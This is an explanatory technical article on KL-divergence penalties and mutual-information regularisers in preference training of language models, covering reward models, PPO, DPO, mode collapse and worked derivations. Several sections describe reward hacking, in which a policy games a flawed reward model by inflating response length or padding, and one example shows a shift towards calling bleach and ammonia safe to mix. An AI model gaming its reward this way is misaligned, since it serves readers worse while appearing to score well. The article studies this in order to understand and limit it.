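# KL-Divergence Penalties and Mutual-Information Regularisers in Preference-Optimised Language Models

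## What is being constrained when a language model is trained on preferences?

Developers add KL-divergence penalties and mutual-information regularisers to a language model's training objective when training it on human preferences. Preference training makes responses more likely when they score well on a learned estimate of what people prefer. Because the estimate is flawed, optimising for it far enough produces text that scores well but serves readers badly. A KL penalty counters this by reducing the score more as the model moves further from a frozen earlier version of itself. Mutual-information regularisers act on other quantities, most often how much a response depends on its prompt, which some reduce and others increase.

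### The training procedure

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, written x, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the response, written y, is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

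π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The model has a separate distribution over all possible responses for each prompt. Preference training changes these distributions, and a penalty limits how they can change.

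The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard procedure (RLHF) as three steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model only continues text, so after "What is the capital of France?" it may produce "What is the capital of Germany?". Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example prompts with good responses until it answers the question. Developers usually freeze a copy of the model at this point to serve as the reference model, π_ref(y|x).

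Next comes the reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which gives a preference pair: a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. To turn pairs into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparison from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j to the strength of i divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns that fraction into a function of the gap between scores:

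P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

A score gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is itself a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, r(x,y). Training minimises −log P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score would fit the data equally well. The loss also has no term for why annotators preferred one response to the other.

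In the reinforcement-learning step, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy no longer has example answers to imitate, so the reward model's score is the only signal of quality.

### A reward model that favours length

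The score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality it stands in for, which researchers can only approximate with human raters, other models acting as judges, or benchmarks.

Response length is the standard example of the two diverging. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common failure of this kind. Annotators tend to prefer the longer of two responses, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests this may be because they associate length with thoroughness.

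Preference data can favour longer answers only slightly, yet a reward model trained on it can favour them strongly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined WebGPT, a collection of human judgements on answers to open-ended questions, and found that annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. They then trained a reward model on those judgements. Among eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average, although it agreed with the annotators on only 61.5% of pairs. The model learned little from most pairs. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and the great majority of its confident errors were on pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter one.

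Singhal and colleagues then ran PPO against reward models trained on three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within a band, where length is nearly constant. In the results below, β is the weight on a KL penalty, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

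| Preference data | Mean tokens before PPO | After PPO, β = 0.04 | After PPO, β = 0.12 | Share of reward gain not due to length, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (open-ended questions) | 100 | 230 | 120 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 250 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic preferences) | 59 | 94 | 97 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length, and almost all of the reward gain came from the added length. Stack probably looks better because its responses started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

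All these runs used a KL penalty, so they understate what happens without one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that plain PPO drove responses towards the maximum length the model could generate, while PPO with a KL penalty gave shorter ones. But the penalty is an imprecise way to control length. Tripling β on WebGPT cut the total reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20, while the part of the gain that length did not explain stayed near zero (0.02 before, 0.03 after). On RLCD, responses were slightly longer under the tighter constraint.

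This doesn't prove that the true reward fell. Language models standing in for human annotators preferred the long WebGPT answers to the fine-tuned model's answers in 58% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues caution that these judges may also have a length bias, and the judges preferred answers from PPO trained on a reward computed from length alone in 56% of comparisons.

A newer experiment comes closer to showing a fall. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, against a learned reward. On Alpaca-Eval, a chat benchmark, its responses grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score dropped from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. A variant that scaled down the reward for long responses scored 44.1 on Alpaca-Eval and 85.9 on Arena-Hard, with about 1,000 fewer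 tokens on the latter, so the extra length did not improve either score.

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. The Alpaca-Eval result fits this definition but the Arena-Hard result does not, so whether over-optimisation occurred depends on which benchmark is used to measure true reward. Other experiments have tracked both rewards during training and found the point at which true reward began to fall.

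Correcting a reward model's length bias can make it less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation between score and length fell to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer response. Corrections can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one that Li and colleagues used, on school mathematics. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). Length affected all five models. An older one rewarded padding, while several newer ones gave correct answers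 lower scores when they were padded.

Because reward models err in both directions, developers also limit drift, which is how far the policy moves from the reference model as it is trained to raise its reward score. The choice of measure determines which changes count as drift. Drift on WebGPT was 130 tokens per answer when measured by length. A measure of the difference between probability distributions also captures changes in wording, tone and content that don't affect length.

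### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The usual measures come from information theory. They are in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A toy policy with two responses, one short and one long, is enough to show how each measure works.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

If the policy gives the short and the long response with probability 0.5 each, its entropy is log 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes. If it gives the long response with probability 0.9 and the short one with probability 0.1, its entropy is 0.325 nats. A policy that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero.

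The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL(P || Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under P than under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are two possible responses, one long and one short. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and training raises the policy's probability of the long one to 0.9, then KL(π || π_ref) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

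Swapping the two distributions gives 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric, because the distribution written first supplies the weights for the average. If the policy gives only the long response, its divergence from a reference model that gives both responses equally often is 0.693 nats. In the opposite order the divergence is infinite, because the reference model produces short responses and the policy assigns them probability zero.

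The KL penalty uses KL(π || π_ref), known as the reverse KL. It grows only modestly if the policy drops half of the reference model's repertoire, but sharply if the policy adopts a response that the reference model almost never gives. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL in the opposite direction, KL(p_data || π), where p_data is the distribution of example responses. Because the entropy of the examples is constant, this is equivalent to minimising the average of −log π(y|x), the ordinary training loss, which is large wherever the policy gives little probability to something in the data.

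Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Take the prompt X and the response Y, and let π̄(y) be the marginal response distribution, meaning the distribution of the policy's responses averaged over all prompts. Then

I(X;Y) = average over prompts of KL(π(·|x) || π̄) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of π̄ and H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the response once the prompt is known. Imagine two equally common prompts, one asking for the capital of France and one asking how a refrigerator works. The policy gives a long response with probability 0.1 to the question about France and 0.9 to the question about the refrigerator. Averaged over both, short and long are equally likely, so each prompt contributes 0.368 nats and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. Seeing whether a response is short or long removes about half of the uncertainty about which prompt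 produced it.

If training against a reward model that favours length continues until the policy always gives long responses to both prompts, the mutual information drops to zero, because the response no longer depends on the prompt. With the original policy as the reference model, the KL divergence is 0.105 nats for the refrigerator prompt and 2.303 for the France prompt, an average of 1.204. A KL penalty would therefore be large for this policy, while a penalty on mutual information would be zero.

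### Reward minus β times a penalty

Regularised preference training maximises an objective of the form

average of r(x,y) − β × penalty

with the average running over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. At β = 0 nothing checks the pursuit of the reward, and a larger β means a tighter constraint. When the penalty is KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x)) averaged over prompts, the subtracted term is the KL penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use it, and many rival regularisers have appeared in one generation of models only to disappear in the next. The objective has a known optimal policy, from which direct preference optimisation (DPO) derives a way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

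β works as an exchange rate between reward and drift. In the WebGPT experiment β was 0.04 and PPO raised the reward by 0.82, so by the objective's own arithmetic the change paid for itself as long as it cost less than 0.82/0.04 = 20.5 nats per response. Over a response of 230 tokens that is about 0.09 nats per token. At β = 0.12 the same gain would justify at most 6.8 nats. Reward models differ in the spread of their scores, and some implementations rescale them, so equal values of β in two experiments need not mean equally tight constraints.

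In preference training, "mutual-information regulariser" can refer to several methods. Some subtract β × I(prompt; response) from the reward, which makes responses depend less on prompts. Others raise I(prompt; response) to keep responses specific to the prompt. A third group trains an information bottleneck, a representation that keeps much of the information about the preference label and little about the rest of the input, and then penalises drift measured in that representation. A fourth replaces the preference loss with one that trains the model to raise a bound on the mutual information between two variables, which depend on the method.

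## What does the KL penalty hold fixed?

Under the KL penalty, training can change the odds between any two responses from their reference-model values only by a factor that depends on β and the difference in the responses' rewards. This follows from an exact solution of the penalised objective.

### The optimal policy

Take one prompt x and let the policy be any probability distribution over responses. The objective is

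J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm and taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The denominator is the reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with reward. These products don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution:

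π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x) || π*(·|x))

Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to describe training as distribution matching, because maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the policy's divergence from π*. The penalty itself measures the policy's divergence from π_ref.

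Suppose the prompt asks how a refrigerator works and there are three possible responses, one of which is padded with repetition. The reference model almost never produces the padded response, but the reward model gives it too high a score.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.456 | 0.018 |
| Long answer | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.087 |
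| Padded answer | 0.01 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.895 |

At β = 1 the three products are 0.600, 0.643 and 0.074, and dividing each by their sum, 1.317, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.215 under the reference model to 0.356, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At β = 0.25 the average reward is 1.834, the divergence is 3.83 nats, and the optimal policy gives the padded answer nine times out of ten.

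### Odds, rare responses and separate prompts

Each prompt has its own Z(x), so the optimum for one prompt doesn't depend on how the policy responds to any other. A real network shares parameters across prompts, so an update on one will affect others, but the objective itself doesn't link them. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum.

Z(x) cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the result as

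log [π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β

The reference model gives the short refrigerator answer 1.54 times as often as the long one. The long answer's reward is higher by 0.5, so at β = 1 the ratio falls by a factor of exp(0.5) = 1.65, to 0.93. The padded answer does not affect this ratio, however high its reward.

Under the optimal policy, a rare response becomes as likely as a common one when its reward advantage equals β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is in the reference model. The padded answer is 60 times rarer than the short one, and log 60 is 4.09, so the required advantage is 4.09 at β = 1 and 1.02 at β = 0.25. Its actual advantage is 2, so it is more likely than the short answer at β = 0.25 but not at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this threshold in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, including two groups with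 high rewards. They calculated that the optimal policy would switch from the more common group to the better-rewarded one at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

At the values of β that developers use, this protection can be weak. PPO's average reward gain on WebGPT is 0.82. At β = 0.04, a response with that much reward advantage over another can be 800 million times less likely under the reference model and still end up equally likely after optimisation. How often reward models make errors that large depends on the tails of their error distribution, which must be measured.

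Rewards behave differently when an automatic checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out and the relative odds of its correct answers unchanged. The optimum's KL divergence from the reference model therefore cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the reference model's accuracy, which is 2.3 nats for a model that is right 10% of the time. Reaching 90% accuracy from that model takes β = 0.23, while a reference model that is right half the time gets there at β = 0.45. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the reference model, even when the reward scale is identical.

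### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales the result. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and π* is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a constant from all of them ensures this. For example, suppose the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

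The training objective comes out of the same reading. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so at β = 1

log Z(x) = log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)) ≥ Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x))

The right-hand side is the penalised reward. Maximising it tightens a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence, a technique that statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for any β.

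On this view, the penalty helps define the target. Without it, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A weaker penalty makes the reward count as stronger evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest, while under a very weak penalty the reward is taken as almost certain truth.

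The Bayesian reading also lets us distinguish a bad target from a poor approximation of a good one. At β = 0.25, the padded refrigerator answer dominates the posterior itself, so the target is bad and a better training algorithm would produce more padding. But when r comes from a model of pairwise preferences, exp(r/β) is a likelihood only because we define it as one, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

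### DPO and its constraint

The formula for π* can also run backwards, from a policy to the reward for which it is optimal:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, as *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) sets out. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) cancels. With the policy in training, π, in place of π*, the probability that an annotator chooses y_c over y_r is

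P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log (π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log (π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))]))

DPO uses the same loss that trains a reward model, the average of −log P over the preference pairs, with β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this reward the implicit reward.

The constraint enters the loss through the log-ratios, which measure every change from the reference model, and through β, which sets how large a change the data justify. The KL divergence itself does not appear. If annotators choose one response over another 73% of the time, the two responses' implicit rewards should differ by 1. Their log-ratios must then differ by 10 nats at β = 0.1, or by 2 nats at β = 0.5.

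The policy that minimises the loss is π* if there are unlimited comparisons of every response and the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Real datasets are far smaller. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that a related method, which fits the log-ratio equation by least squares, identifies π* if the data cover every possible response and the network can represent π*. The loss does not directly constrain responses that are missing from the data.

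Suppose the preference data compare only the short and the long refrigerator answers. The DPO loss then depends only on the odds between those two. At β = 1 the optimum gives the padded answer a probability of 0.056, with 0.08 nats of drift. A policy that gives it 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 between the other answers in the same ratio has the same DPO loss, with 3.82 nats of drift. PPO would sample the padded answer from that policy and apply the KL penalty to it, but DPO never samples from the policy.

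The constraint is weaker still when each pair is labelled only once. The chosen response is then preferred in every comparison of that pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. A larger β makes the loss flatten out sooner but never gives it a minimum, so the stopping point depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how the network generalises.

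Sparse data also cause problems when there is a separate reward model. Citing earlier work, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-optimisation under KL regularisation partly to reward models that must extrapolate beyond their data. The policy then moves towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### Entropy and cross-entropy

The penalty combines two pressures that developers sometimes want to control separately. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the identity

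−KL(π || π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

The entropy H(π) raises the objective when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The other term, the negative cross-entropy, lowers the objective when the policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference model. For the optimal refrigerator policy at β = 0.25, the cross-entropy is 4.21 nats and the entropy is 0.38 nats, and their difference is the 3.83 nats of drift. Nearly all the cross-entropy comes from the padded answer.

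Without the entropy term, the best policy would always give the response with the highest r + β log π_ref, which is the long answer at β = 1. Removing the cross-entropy term instead would make the optimal policy proportional to exp(r/β), so gibberish would be as likely as good prose whenever the reward model scored them equally.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that giving both terms the same weight causes standard RLHF and DPO to amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. The odds formula confirms this when β is small. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one of two responses that the reference model gives equally often. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then log 4. At β = 1, the optimal odds are 4 to 1, which matches the annotators, but at β = 0.1 they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one.

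The paper's remedy is to weight the two terms separately. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum when a further weight η goes on entropy alone:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(x,y)/(β+η))

Setting β = 0.1 and η = 0.9 restores the annotators' odds of 4 to 1. It also raises every reference probability to the power 0.1, so a response 60 times rarer than another counts as only 1.5 times rarer. This increases diversity but weakens the constraint on fluency, because text that is improbable under the reference model includes a lot of bad text.

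### Reverse KL, forward KL and other divergences

In a forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref || π), the reference model supplies the weights, so responses it rarely gives hardly count. The optimum has a different form:

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x,y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the refrigerator example at β = 1, the padded answer gets a probability of 0.45 under a forward penalty and 0.056 under the usual reverse one. At β = 0.25 the two penalties allow it 0.86 and 0.90, but the forward penalty keeps the short answer at 0.075, four times its probability under the reverse penalty.

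*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates how forward and reverse KL respond when a policy starts producing a new and unusual kind of output. The reference distribution is a bell curve. The policy shifts the main peak slightly and moves 5% of its probability to a second peak six standard deviations away. Adding the second peak raises the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving that peak further out increases the reverse KL with the square of the distance but barely changes the forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore better for catching exploits that the reference model would almost never produce.

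There is less experimental evidence from language models. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the policy's entropy too high for this task.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the labels textbooks often use, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mode-covering" for forward KL, apply only when the model is too limited to match the target. In that case, minimising reverse KL can settle on one peak of the target. A flexible enough model can reach the target by minimising either divergence, and the penalty determines what that target is. They also show that maximising reward minus a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target.

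The distinction still matters for forgetting. Lambert describes an account by Chen and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL to its examples, preserves old abilities less well than reinforcement learning, though one might expect the opposite. On this account, fitting the examples pulls probability away from the model's earlier behaviour, while reinforcement learning can move a newer behaviour towards the target and leave older ones unchanged.

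Both directions of KL are f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over responses from the reference model, with f(1) = 0. The function u log u gives reverse KL and −log u gives forward KL. Wu and colleagues show that, for suitable f, the optimal policy is π_ref · (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β), where r is the reward and λ is a constant. The choice of f therefore determines how fast a response's probability grows with its reward. Under reverse KL, a response becomes 90 times more likely if its reward is 4.5β higher than that of a response whose probability is unchanged. Adding (u − 1)² to f, as Huang and colleagues did to reduce over-optimisation, raises the required gap to 182.5β. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extended DPO to this family and found that forward KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties made PPO unstable when included in the reward, because their values vary much more widely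 than those of reverse KL.

### Does the objective favour collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the optimal policy lacks diversity, so even perfect training would concentrate probability on few responses. They count an optimal policy as diverse only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability.

The formula supports part of this. For two responses with equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of about 10⁴³ to 1 at β = 0.001, but 12 to 1 at β = 0.04. Concentration depends on the size of β relative to the spread of rewards, and raising β always moves the optimum closer to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts. That seems the better explanation.

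When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the reward term in the odds formula vanishes, and they keep their reference odds at every β. If the reference model favours one by 99 to 1, so does the optimum, and lowering β does not improve the rarer one's odds against the other. *SAGE* (2026) describes training with right-or-wrong rewards as increasingly concentrating probability where the reference model already puts it. At the optimum, probability does concentrate on correct answers as a group, but a 60 to 40 ratio between two of them does not change.

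In practice, training can narrow a model's outputs much further than the KL-penalised optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across four values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The optimum keeps the starting odds between equally rewarded answers, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. It explains the others only if those odds already favoured 1 extremely heavily.

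Dymetman's work suggests two other causes of collapse. In a toy problem with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct, a model too simple to represent the filtered optimum put 97% of its probability on one sequence at β = 0.1. A model that could represent the optimum also collapsed when trained from the reference at small β, but much less when training started from a solution at a moderate β. He presents this as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee.

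The title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a stronger claim than the abstract of the conference version, which says that common settings "tend to" specify concentrated targets. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* makes the opposite claim, that KL regularisation prevents collapse because every response keeps a nonzero probability. This is correct but weak, because a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³.

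GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that the optimum gives them equal probability. With this adjustment, many runs in the 1-or-2 task produced both answers about equally often. On creative prompts, with a reverse KL penalty, the method scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 for a standard algorithm, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. The adjustment also removes the reference model's influence on the relative probabilities of responses above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and β = 1, it would raise the probability of the padded refrigerator answer from 5.6% to 34%, so it suits tasks with a reliable checker better than tasks with a learned reward.

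### Equal costs for unequal changes

The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities of responses, not their meaning. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between "Keep it in the fridge" and "Store it in the fridge". Shifting the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.368 nats. If the reference model is evenly split on whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, shifting to 0.9 in favour of "safe" adds the same penalty. Only the reward can distinguish the two changes, so if the reward model fails to detect the danger, the objective penalises the shift towards "safe" no more than the change of verb.

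The KL penalty can be larger for a true and helpful answer in an unusual style than for a false one in a familiar style. Keeping the reference model's errors incurs no penalty. If the reference model gives a false answer nine times as often as the true one, the true answer needs a reward advantage of 2.2β to become equally likely.

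## What does a mutual-information penalty hold fixed instead?

A mutual-information penalty keeps the policy's response distribution for each prompt close to its average distribution over all prompts. It does this by subtracting β × I(prompt; response) from the reward. The average itself can move anywhere without penalty, because the objective contains no reference model.

### From data compression to decision-making

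The objective comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much detail a compressed copy must keep to be good enough. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the theory's central quantity. Take an original X, a compressed version Z and a distortion d(X,Z), which measures the loss from using Z in place of X. The rate-distortion function is

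R(D) = the smallest I(X;Z) for which the average of d(X,Z) is at most D

Now let the original be a prompt, the compressed version a response, and the distortion the reward lost by not giving the best response. The problem is then to reach a given average reward with responses that reveal as little as possible about their prompts. Putting a weight on the information, instead of a fixed limit, gives

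average of r(x,y) − β × I(X;Y)

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, point out that making a single decision under a mutual-information penalty is mathematically the problem Claude Shannon posed in 1959. They treat the decision-maker as a communication channel that takes in the state of the world and outputs an action. A channel with limited capacity has to drop the information about the state that matters least to the reward.

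Economists call the same trade-off rational inattention. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, trace its use in economics to Christopher Sims's 2003 work, which describes people as having a limited capacity to process information when they make decisions. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, apply the objective to prompts and responses to derive a variant of DPO. All three papers multiply the information term by 1/β, so a large β in them corresponds to a small β in the formulas below.

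### The optimal policy

Let q be any distribution over responses that doesn't depend on the prompt. For every prompt and response,

log [π(y|x) / q(y)] = log [π(y|x) / π̄(y)] + log [π̄(y) / q(y)]

Average both sides over prompts and over the policy's responses. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The other term depends only on the response, and the policy's responses across all prompts follow π̄, so its average is KL(π̄ || q). Therefore

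average KL(π(·|x) || q) = I(X;Y) + KL(π̄ || q)

The last term is zero when q equals π̄ and positive otherwise. Mutual information is thus the smallest average KL divergence from the policy to any prompt-independent prior, and π̄ achieves it. Enami and Kashima (2025) reach the same conclusion with Lagrange multipliers in *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*.

Maximising reward minus β × I(X;Y) is therefore the same as maximising reward minus β × average KL(π || q) over both π and q. With q fixed, this is the ordinary KL-penalised problem with q as the reference model, and its solution is the reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled. With π fixed, the best q is π̄. At the optimum both conditions hold:

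π*(y|x) = π̄*(y) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π̄*(y) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The formula looks like the one for a KL penalty, but it is not an explicit solution, because π̄* is itself the average of π*. Averaging both sides over prompts and dividing by π̄*(y) gives a test for which responses the optimal policy uses:

average over prompts of exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) = 1 for every response in use

For a response that the policy never gives, the same average must be at most 1, because otherwise giving the response occasionally would raise the objective. When the policy is optimal for q, the objective equals β times the average of log Z(x). This is a concave function of q, so these conditions are enough to identify the optimum.

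Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published an algorithm for this kind of problem in 1972. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the prior fixed and set the policy to q(y) exp(r(x,y)/β), rescaled for each prompt.
2. Hold the policy fixed and set the prior to the policy's average over prompts.

Neither step can lower the objective. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the alternation converges to an optimum. If the starting policy gives all K possible responses equal probability, the average shortfall over the first M rounds is at most β log K / M. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log K is 1,151, so the bound is weak for a language model. It would also be impossible to store a probability for each response.

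The proof assumes that the policy doesn't affect which states come up. This is true when prompts come from a fixed dataset, but not in a game, where each action helps determine the next state.

### Two prompts with different answers

Suppose prompt x₁ makes up 80% of the data and its correct answer is A. Prompt x₂ makes up the other 20% and its correct answer is B. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, starting from a prior that gives A and B equal probability, Blahut-Arimoto proceeds as follows.

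| Round | Prior probability of A | Correct on x₁ | Correct on x₂ | Average reward | Reward minus average KL to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.639 | 82.8% | 60.6% | 0.783 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 88.6% | 48.7% | 0.806 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 30.8% | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.958 | 98.4% | 10.6% | 0.809 | 0.792 |
| Limit | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.800 |

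Because x₁ is more common, the policy's average leans towards A. The new prior then favours A on both prompts, which moves the average further towards A. In the limit the policy always answers A. Its responses carry no information about the prompt, so the penalty is zero and the net reward is 0.80. Answering both prompts correctly would earn a reward of 1 but require 0.50 nats of information about the prompt, and the penalty would reduce the net reward to 0.50.

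The test for unused responses gives the exact point at which B disappears. If the policy always answers A, then Z(x₁) = exp(1/β) and Z(x₂) = 1, so B stays out as long as

0.8 exp(−1/β) + 0.2 exp(1/β) ≤ 1

Substituting a = exp(1/β) turns this into (a − 1)(a − 4) ≤ 0. Since a is always above 1, the condition is a ≤ 4, or β ≥ 1/log 4, which is about 0.72. For any β in this range, the optimal policy always answers A.

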